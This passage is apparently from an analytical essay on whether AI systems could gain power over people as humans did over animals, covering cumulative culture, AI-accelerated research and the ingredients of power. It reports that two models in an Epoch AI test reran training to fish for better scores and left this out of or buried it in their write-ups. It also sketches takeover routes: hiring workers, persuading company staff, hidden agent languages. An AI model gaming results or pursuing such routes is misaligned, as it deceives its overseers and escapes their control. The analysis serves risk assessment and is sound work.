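Ngo considers why no other animal developed advanced culture. He assigns a 45% probability to the explanation Christiano's argument requires, which is that evolution did not select for advanced culture directly. Language, for example, is useless without both a speaker and a listener, and the listener has to be able to trust the speaker. But altruism faces similar obstacles and has evolved in many animals, perhaps starting among relatives, so Ngo finds it odd that the beginnings of culture did not evolve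 in the same way.

He gives 40% to the possibility that culture is not very useful until an animal's other abilities are good enough. Lewis and Laland's work supports this, since a small gain in how accurately skills are passed on can make them last much longer. He gives the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve without those other abilities. If culture depended on better memory or social skill, steady progress in one ability can suddenly unlock another. Aiming at usefulness throughout would not prevent such a jump.

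Muthukrishna's simulation also suggests that culture is hard to start, because the first learners have little worth copying. Language models don't face that obstacle. They have had a vast store of human writing to learn from since they were first built, so they would not suddenly gain access to accumulated knowledge as our ancestors did.

Developers could still miss something else. Ngo points to neural networks, which underlie today's leading AI systems. Researchers dismissed their potential after *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, described the networks' limitations. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for a chimpanzee.

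Christiano could answer with evidence from AI Impacts, a research group, that sudden jumps are rare in other technologies. Ngo replies that AI differs from most of them because an automatic training process does much of the detailed design, and the computing power available to it grows quickly. Suppose a new method doubles what a given amount of computing achieves. It is worth an extra 100 units if researchers discover it when training runs use 100, but an extra 10,000 if they discover it when runs use 10,000. A late discovery can therefore cause a bigger jump. If the method were worth a fixed 100 units, delay would make it matter less.

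Ngo also suspects that developers may not be able to train directly for the abilities they want. They might train systems on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that broader abilities follow. Evolution produced scientists in a similarly indirect way.

A commenter objects that what developers select for matters more than how skilfully they do it. Even clumsy developers would make steady progress in usefulness if they always judged systems by how useful they were. Ngo responds with a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for their progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would presumably expect much smoother progress than in human history, while Ngo leans slightly towards expecting a similar jump. Nobody has run anything like this experiment, so the disagreement rests mostly on intuition.

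If the two claims are independent, Ngo's figures give only a 15% chance that both are true. Yet he became only slightly more confident that AI will advance very fast. He reasons that the human example is just one argument for that conclusion, so defending the example against one objection strengthens the conclusion only a little.

### A step that can happen only once

Another reply is that humans went from having no cumulative culture to having some, and that nobody can take that step again. Vinding calls it a "zero-to-one" difference. Humans went from having no physics to predicting the motion of the planets very accurately, and an AI system can improve those predictions only slightly. They also went from using only the energy in their food to harnessing hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. An AI system might help them harness more, but it would be extending an ability they already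 have.

The argument fits Henrich's view that human power comes from accumulated know-how. If he is right, an AI system that added to knowledge somewhat faster than people would resemble a brilliant colleague. It would join an economy that already accumulates knowledge, whereas early humans built up know-how that other animals could not use.

But the step from zero to one in cumulative culture brought little power at first. That step probably came more than half a million years before the Australian extinctions, and human power grew fastest after 1850. By then people had long been accumulating knowledge, but they now had more of it and were adding to it faster. Vinding himself says the leap happened mainly between early humans and modern ones. It is therefore a poor example of a single step, and AI could take the same process much further.

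Vinding also uses chess to argue that there may be less room for improvement above human ability than people imagine. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, a beginner scores about 300 and the highest human rating ever is 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would reach about 3,600. The best human would then be about 2,600 points above a beginner but only about 700 below a perfect player.

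He acknowledges that chess is a limited game. Even there, a player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect about 1.5% of the available points. A person can understand every rule of chess, and the general principles by which a computer chooses its moves, and still lose to it almost every time. Vinding is probably right that humans could understand an advanced AI far better than chimpanzees understand humans, but that understanding would not necessarily let humans control it.

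### When a difference of degree is enough

If one group accumulates know-how faster than another, that alone can give it a large advantage, even when both groups are able to accumulate it. Suppose two groups start with equal know-how, and one doubles it every 20 years while the other doubles it every year. After five years, the slower group has about 1.2 times what it started with and the faster group has 32 times.

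People with cumulative culture can still lose control to others who have more of it, as happened in Tasmania. British colonists took control of the island within about 30 years of founding their first settlement there in 1803, even though the Aboriginal Tasmanians also had language and technology handed down over many generations. Disease and the number of colonists mattered as well as weapons, so the case does not isolate the effect of technology.

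The arithmetic assumes that the slower group cannot learn from the faster one. If people can understand and use whatever AI systems discover, each discovery adds to human power too, as Vinding's picture suggests. The gap would widen only if the discoveries stayed secret, came too fast for people to absorb, or were useful only to machines.

There may be further steps that humans have never taken. A person needs about 20 years to grow up and learn a trade, and passes on only part of what they know. Developers can copy a trained AI model exactly, including everything it learned. Transmission fidelity in the earlier formula for how long a skill lasts is then almost 1, and a skill need never disappear for lack of an apprentice.

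It has always been possible to copy AI models, however, and this has not yet made them dominant. Copying may become decisive only when a model can do most of what a skilled person does. Copies also tend to share mistakes. In Henrich's population model, learners who all make the same errors add little to improvement, so a million copies of one AI model may contribute less than a million different minds of similar ability. Copies that could pool everything they learned separately would be a bigger departure from human culture.

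### Learning that dies with the learner

Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that almost everything animals learn is lost when they die. Only genetic changes accumulate, and they do so just once per generation.

Pope estimates how much learning is lost with each generation by supposing that a brain makes two small adjustments per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. If people pass on one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture accumulates information roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. On this account, the human jump happened because culture preserved some of the learning that had previously been lost with each generation.

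AI developers waste much less learning than this. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, and the finished model keeps what it has learned. The equivalent of evolution would be to train billions of separate systems, then delete them all and keep only a slight change to the starting design. Developers do start each new model from scratch, but reusing the old work would save little because each generation uses so much more computing power. If every model uses ten times as much as the last, all the earlier ones together used about 11% as much as the newest.

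The figure of 100,000 is only an illustration, because a tiny adjustment in one brain and a genetic change across a species are not comparable units of information, and Pope assumes the share of what they learn that people pass on. If culture had sped up accumulation that much from the start, its effects should have appeared sooner than they did. Early humans probably passed on a much smaller share, or were too few to keep what they learned.

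AI systems also lose some of what they learn. When a model works out how to fix an unusual fault during a task, its other copies don't benefit unless someone records the solution or uses it in training. An efficient way to collect these lessons could produce a smaller version of the gain in learning that culture once gave humans. Pope's argument makes a repeat of the human jump unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that today's methods waste something important.

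Pope thinks AI could still progress quickly by other routes. AI systems could help with research that produces better AI systems, and progress could speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They could also gather their own training data, for instance by running biology experiments much faster than human scientists. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study while it happens.

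### AI research speeds up

There is now evidence about the first of these routes. From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

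METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. The main public evidence is an index of scores from many tests, which has risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

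That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other choices of method give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that an unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later speed-up look larger than it was. The tests also cover tasks with clear goals and gradable results, so progress on messier work may be slower.

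METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as the cause. It guessed that AI's own help with research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

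Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but more code does not mean proportionally more research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates from the increase in code that coding tools alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

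Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how researchers' work could speed up far more than the models' progress does. Suppose better methods and more computing power each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four units while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. Finding those methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, tripling the contribution from better methods takes nine times as much work.

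Cotra estimates this at about four to nine times, and she suggests that the speed-up needed now may be about ten times because the easiest ideas are already used up. Her estimate is close to the staff's answer of 12, but it depends on a simple model of research, and the staff's answer came from emoji votes, so the agreement only weakly supports either.

### Gradual progress and short warning

In one year, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. This doubling is far smaller than the 100,000-fold change that Pope attributes to culture, and it is what one would expect from his account of AI helping with AI research. The public evidence shows no sign of a single leap like the one from ape to human.

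Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single sudden improvement with Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. Anthropic gave that model to selected organisations in April 2026. A single improvement would look more like the overlooked idea that Ngo describes. Adding Anthropic's internal models to the graph makes a lasting acceleration more likely, but Anthropic has removed so many details that outsiders cannot rule out that an overlooked idea contributed.

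The acceleration may also compound. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If it doubles each year, to four and then eight times the old rate, they will bring 14. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottleneck holding progress back. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life". Cotra points out that further improvements may also become harder to find, so compounding is possible but not established.

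This evidence supports Christiano and Pope on the shape of progress so far, but it doesn't support Vinding's expectation that AI will simply add to a common stock of knowledge. Anthropic said it removed details from METR's findings because they could help other developers speed up. For now the secrecy is between groups of people, and the people at Anthropic can still read what their AI systems produce. Still, the example shows that one group can use AI to gain know-how and keep it from everyone else.

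Progress without a jump can also leave little time to react. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was less than double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Cotra concludes from METR's findings that the company has probably crossed that threshold already.

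Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are also becoming harder to measure, and outsiders cannot test a company's unreleased models at all. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a threshold like the one they propose for human brains would shorten the warning before AI surpasses people. Fast, partly hidden progress could shorten it too, even if AI never crosses such a threshold.

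## What an AI would need to gain power as humans did

Even rapid progress in AI might not give AI systems much power over people if it mainly improves their reasoning. On the cultural account, humans gained power over other species through cooperation and know-how passed down over generations. An AI that reasoned better than any person would then still need some equivalent of both.

### A genius in the Stone Age

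*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) uses the cultural account to object to the usual argument for AI risk. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, a person of average intelligence in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob has the inventions of many generations around him, and he can deal with millions of people through banks and the internet, while Alice can hope at most for an occasional meeting of several tribes.

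Grace infers that we should not expect a machine to do much better than Alice just because it is as intelligent as a person. She writes that human intelligence without a society achieves a "piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

Grace then argues that geniuses in modern societies live much as other people do. She cites rough estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. The extra money buys a larger share of existing goods, but not the next century's medicine. One person adds so little to a society's technology that someone twice as clever would still add almost nothing.

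Grace thinks people who fear a single clever machine often confuse what one human can do with what a human society can do. The Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people and several years to build the first atomic bombs, even though John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his intelligence, worked on it. So we should not expect a machine somewhat smarter than one person to produce better weapons than 100,000 people did.

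The power people get from society also depends on their position in it. A president and an unemployed person may know the same things but have very different amounts of power. Grace points out that people may choose to give AI systems few rights or roles. She also expects AI systems to sell their work, as a household sells its labour instead of developing its own private technology. The buyers would then get the benefits of the work, and the systems' owners would get the wages.

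The comparison between geniuses and ordinary people is limited because the law helps less intelligent people keep their homes and votes, while chimpanzees have no such protection. Modest income differences between fellow citizens therefore reveal little about what would happen between two groups that do not share a legal system. The Manhattan Project is better evidence, because it shows how much work a new source of power can take even when very clever people are working on it.

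### Grace's concession and Soares's reply

Grace's best guess is that AI systems will easily do better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating with one another. If those abilities made humans powerful, AI systems may be even better placed to compete with humans than the argument from individual intelligence suggests. Her objection mainly weakens the case for fearing that one or a few AI systems only somewhat smarter than people could quickly take over. She accepts that many AI systems could make great progress together.

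In a brief reply on Twitter, Nate Soares pointed to ribosomes, the structures in living cells that read genetic instructions and assemble proteins. Together with the rest of the cell's machinery, they can build almost everything a cell needs, including more ribosomes. Soares takes them to show that some enormous powers are limited mainly by a lack of understanding. If he is right, a mind that understood enough about molecules might build technology far beyond anything for sale, and Grace's picture of a clever worker buying a larger share of existing goods would no longer apply.

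Ribosomes show that machines far better than ours are physically possible. They are weaker evidence that anyone could design such machines by thought alone, because evolution produced ribosomes through an immense amount of trial and error. Soares and Grace therefore differ mostly over how much of invention is thinking and how much is testing. A single system might outdo a society if invention is mostly thinking, but if invention is mostly testing, even a brilliant system would need laboratories, materials and time.

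### Inherited knowledge

AI systems in 2026 have learned from a vast amount of published writing, so they have much of what Alice lacked. But not all inherited knowledge is in writing. Grace gives the example of a factory, whose owner benefits from the ideas built into its machines even if nobody can find those ideas written down.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor find the same gap inside organisations. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten. Language models have read widely but have little practical experience, so AI developers may have to gather this knowledge separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. Some firms will refuse to share it.

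Published knowledge gives AI systems a lead over people only if they add to it faster than people do. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each on the specialised processors that train AI. Without internet access, each model had to invent a new technique for improving an AI system after its main training. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the published technique.

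Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Epoch AI tested newer models whose training data probably included the human paper. They did better but still fell short of the published result, so the models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

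The human technique was a demanding standard for comparison, because researchers had already judged it worth publishing. Many human teams given the same 3,000 hours might also have found nothing. The test also covers only one invention. Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

Both models also misreported their work. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Accurate reporting matters for accumulating knowledge as well as for honesty. Bow makers improve their bows by copying the archers who shoot farthest, which works only if they can tell who those archers are. If AI systems exaggerate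 their successes, other systems and people will copy useless methods.

### Passing on what AI systems learn

Developers can copy a trained model perfectly, but the copy contains only what the model learned in training. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) argues that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, also need a way to keep what they discover while working. It compares agents to physics students, who don't have to rediscover mechanics. A discovery that exists only inside one model is hard for a different model to build on. The paper proposes that agents put their discoveries into a shared body of knowledge that later models and other companies' models can read and revise.

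In some experiments, AI agents already pass knowledge on to other agents. In *GlossoGen* (2026), groups of language models invented new languages while working together, and new agents then learned some of those languages. Only fairly strong models could invent a language, but weaker ones could learn it. The stronger models came up with the languages themselves, which goes a step further than the peanut-box experiment, in which people had to teach the first chimpanzee the solution.

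Learning an invention is different from improving it over generations. *TerraLingua* (2026) reports such improvement in a simulated world of language-model agents. The agents made new artefacts, extended what earlier agents had made, and set up institutions with rules. They did this only when they faced pressure from their environment, had limits on what each could think or remember, and could share artefacts. Under other conditions, the societies collapsed or stopped building on earlier work. The experiments suggest that adding agents, or making them more intelligent or creative, is not enough to produce cumulative culture.

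One possible reason limits help is that an agent that cannot remember everything has to leave records, which others can then use. The result fits the Neanderthals, whose large brains did not make them dominant. But it comes from an artificial world whose designers chose what agents needed and what they could make.

*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) describes a way to design a group of models to accumulate knowledge. The models receive problems near the limit of their ability and solve them independently. Other models check the answers and rank the ones that pass. The best answers go into a shared memory of fixed size, and the models then retrain on that memory so that all of them learn what one of them found.

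Suppose the memory holds 100 answers. Once it is full, a new answer can enter only by replacing one with a lower score, so the average score can never fall. In Henrich's model of human crafts, by contrast, most learners end up worse than the expert they copy, and a small population can slowly lose a skill. The memory's replacement rule prevents such losses, but the scores are only as reliable as the models that assign them. If all the models judge answers by the same mistaken standard, the scores could keep rising while the answers got worse.

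### Ten thousand agents on one problem

AI systems can already work in very large teams. In September 2026, OpenAI used such a team to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Conover (2026) reports in *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that the company used thousands of agents.

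According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the work took up to 10,000 agents and 88 hours. That is at most 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. If an agent does about as much in an hour as a mathematician, the agents could do in four days what would take a research institute years. Nobody knows whether it does, since agents may think faster than people but may also repeat one another's work.

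The groups of agents pursued different approaches, and OpenAI's researchers carried useful ideas between them. Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups". In the totem-pole game, partly connected groups of people did about as well as fully connected ones, perhaps because they explored different options. OpenAI's agents were also partly connected, but people made some of the connections. People also chose the problem and paid for the computers, which probably cost millions of dollars to run.

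Grace allows for this kind of success. She imagines that several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve one of difficulty ten. Society as a whole then can't solve one either, so the first AI to do so surpasses all of society while being only slightly better than the best person. AI may therefore be able to overtake humanity in mathematics without matching most of what humanity does.

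It also suits large teams of agents. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, so agents can build on one another's results without trusting one another. The people who improved a rolling wheel without understanding it had a similar advantage, because every trial gave them a clear result within seconds. Epoch AI's task had a score too, but the models could raise it through luck. Many other kinds of work have no clear score.

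OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes a second large team, from October 2026. OpenAI worked with Scripps Research and the company PerturbAI to run thousands of agents in parallel on data from millions of brain cells. The agents picked out promising leads, which are less certain than a proof because scientists still have to test them on real cells.

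Teams of this size weaken Grace's comparison with the Manhattan Project. If 100,000 people worked for three years at 2,000 hours a year, the project took 600 million hours. About 70,000 agents running day and night could work that many hours in one year. But many of the project's workers built and operated factories, which software agents cannot do without machines or people to act for them. Grace treats the total amount of AI labour as an open question. She thinks AI systems whose combined ability was slightly greater than von Neumann's probably couldn't take over the world, but systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could.

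### Would AI agents cooperate better than people?

Grace also compares AI with corporations, which pursue goals and can do far more than any individual, yet which people mostly keep under control. She argues that the usual case for AI risk would wrongly imply that corporations will destroy us, unless its proponents explain how corporations differ from AI. Soares replied that people cannot be combined into a superintelligent corporation, and that if they could, he would worry about its goals too.

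Corporations are limited partly by their employees, who have interests of their own and can resign, report a crime or do as little as possible. People in a large group are often better off letting others do the work, whereas an agent that cared only about the group's total output would do its share. Copies of one AI model that shared a goal could therefore cooperate without the laws, payments and reputations that humans need to cooperate on a large scale.

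Copies of an AI do not necessarily share a goal, though. Two rival companies can give the same model opposing tasks, and the copies may then work against each other as the companies' employees do. Nobody knows how far their common training would outweigh their different instructions.

Agents might also coordinate in ways that people cannot follow. *GlossoGen* cites earlier work in which agents with a reason to hide their messages often developed ways of communicating that people could not understand. In its own experiments, weaker models could learn the invented languages, so testing whether a model can invent a secret language might miss models that can use one.

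### Physical means

Even a well-coordinated team of AI agents can move objects only through machines or people, whereas an Inuit hunter could pick up a harpoon and act alone. The agents also run on computers that people house, power and repair. This makes them more like the Yurok salmon weir than a rifle, because the people who do this work could stop them by withdrawing it.

AI has also gained skill more slowly in the physical world than in games. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other games. Both improved by practising and learning from the results. This took AlphaZero a few hours but self-driving cars more than two decades, because a mistake on the road can kill. The companies developing the cars also needed permission to drive them, and Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo largely because regulators revoked its licence.

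Simulation and cheaper robots may shorten this process. An AI seeking power might also care less about accidents than a car company does. But it would still need equipment to practise on, and frequent accidents would draw attention to it.

An AI would probably get physical means most quickly by using those that people already have. It could hire workers, give instructions to a factory that already takes orders from software, or persuade an official to help. An AI that sought power through engineering might therefore have to begin with the social route.

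### Social standing

AI systems generally cannot vote or own property, and the money they earn goes to their owners. Grace thinks this puts them at a severe disadvantage, because people usually gain power gradually through pay, promotion and alliances. She also argues that people have good reason to distrust AI systems, since nobody understands well enough what the systems value or how they will behave. Epoch AI's experience gives this some support. When a model exaggerates, a researcher has to check every result and so gains less from using it.

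Still, a system can have an important role without any rights. Claude models write most of the code that Anthropic adds to its own software, although they own none of it. Human rulers have also relied on slaves and eunuchs who had great influence but few legal rights. Grace gives the smaller example of an AI that writes advertisements for no pay, which could still gain influence by writing them in a way that also served its own goals.

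Secrecy at AI companies counts against Grace's and Vinding's expectation that AI systems will contribute to a common stock of knowledge. An AI system working inside such a company, with access to its secrets, would start with much more than one household's share of society's technology.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities may keep growing indefinitely. They deny that this must give AI systems power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. In that sense, they write, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before modern technology.

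Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to disaster into two steps. First, greater capability gives AI systems more power, and then people lose control of them. Researchers who worry about superintelligence often assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to make powerful systems share human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining much power. They suggest giving each system access only to what its task requires, monitoring what it does, and installing automatic cut-offs that stop it when something goes wrong.

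Whether this could work depends on who is able to withhold each ingredient of power, and on what might stop them from doing so.

| Ingredient | Who could withhold it | What makes this difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Published knowledge | Developers, before training | Models have already learned much of it |
| Unwritten knowledge | The organisations that have it | Sharing it makes an AI system more useful to them |
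| Copies and large numbers | Whoever owns the computers | Someone could steal a model and run it elsewhere |
| Coordination | Whoever sets up the agents | Agents may use languages that people cannot read |
| Physical means | Factory owners and regulators | Automation is profitable |
| Social standing | Employers and governments | People come to rely on systems that work well |

People can still withhold most of these ingredients, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But withholding them is difficult, mostly because an AI system with more access is more useful to whoever grants it. A company that gives its systems little access may lose business to one that gives them more. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that regulation has ended such races in other industries, and that careless self-driving companies lost out to careful ones. However, they leave out military AI, where rivals have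 the strongest reasons to hand power to AI and no shared regulator to stop them.

They also argue that AI systems should be compared with people who use AI. If people always have tools as good as the best independent AI system, the system may have no great advantage over them. Grace's essay makes a similar point, and a commenter there objects that two AI systems working together should beat a human working with one. This is already true in chess. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a human partner can add almost nothing to a chess program, but they expect few important real-world tasks to be like chess, because most do not depend on extreme speed.

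OpenAI's proof could support either side of this disagreement. People chose the problem and passed ideas between the agents, so it was the work of people using AI. But the agents did nearly all the hours of work, and a later system might be able to pass the ideas along itself. People's role in such work today may therefore be a poor guide to how long they will be needed.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position with less emphasis on power and more on bottlenecks. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but each drug must still go through years of clinical trials. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a "growing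 chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

The chasm is consistent with the contrast between the Navier–Stokes proof and Epoch AI's test. The argument from bottlenecks applies less directly to a struggle for power, because some bottlenecks constrain only those who obey the rules. Clinical trials delay a drug company because the law requires them, but an AI that wanted to make a poison would not wait for approval. It would still have to obtain chemicals and find out whether the poison worked, and these physical bottlenecks would slow it down as they would a law-abiding company.

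### Engineering and persuasion

Humans gained power over other animals by working together to develop and use technology. Loggers could clear a forest without persuading the chimpanzees living there to give it up. The closest AI equivalent would be a large number of systems that together developed technology people could not match and controlled enough machinery to build and use it. In 2026, teams of AI agents can produce important new mathematics, but their output is text, and people still control most of the machinery.

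Studies of how well AI persuades humans are much more relevant to power gained by manipulating people than are cases of animals that cannot bargain. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people, especially those working in teams with simple tools, at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think human persuaders are already close to the limit of what is possible.

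They also criticise how researchers measure persuasion. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, some participants talked with an AI and then only had to say whether they believed a claim, so they risked nothing by changing their minds. In other tests, the AI tried to get participants to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do willingly. Success in such a test does not show that an AI could persuade an engineer to switch off a safety system and risk prison.

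The criticism is fair, but tests that are too easy to show that AI persuasion is dangerous also cannot show that it is safe. Researchers cannot ethically try to talk people into serious crimes, so direct evidence about high-stakes persuasion will probably remain scarce. The prediction rests mainly on a general view of which human abilities are near their limit. It also leaves out offers that serve people's interests. An AI with money could pay someone to receive a parcel or rent a building, and that person might never learn why.

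An AI might gain more influence than a person without being more persuasive. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to do something harmful. A human recruiter who speaks to ten people a day would need 1,000 days, on average, to find one. Ten thousand AI agents that each spoke to ten people a day would find an average of ten every day.

But 99,990 people a day would refuse, and any of them could publish a warning within minutes, which bison that escaped from a drive could not do. A campaign aimed at thousands of strangers would therefore be hard to hide, unless each request seemed harmless. An AI that tried to influence a few well-placed people, such as staff at the company that runs it, would have fewer chances to succeed but would be much harder to notice.
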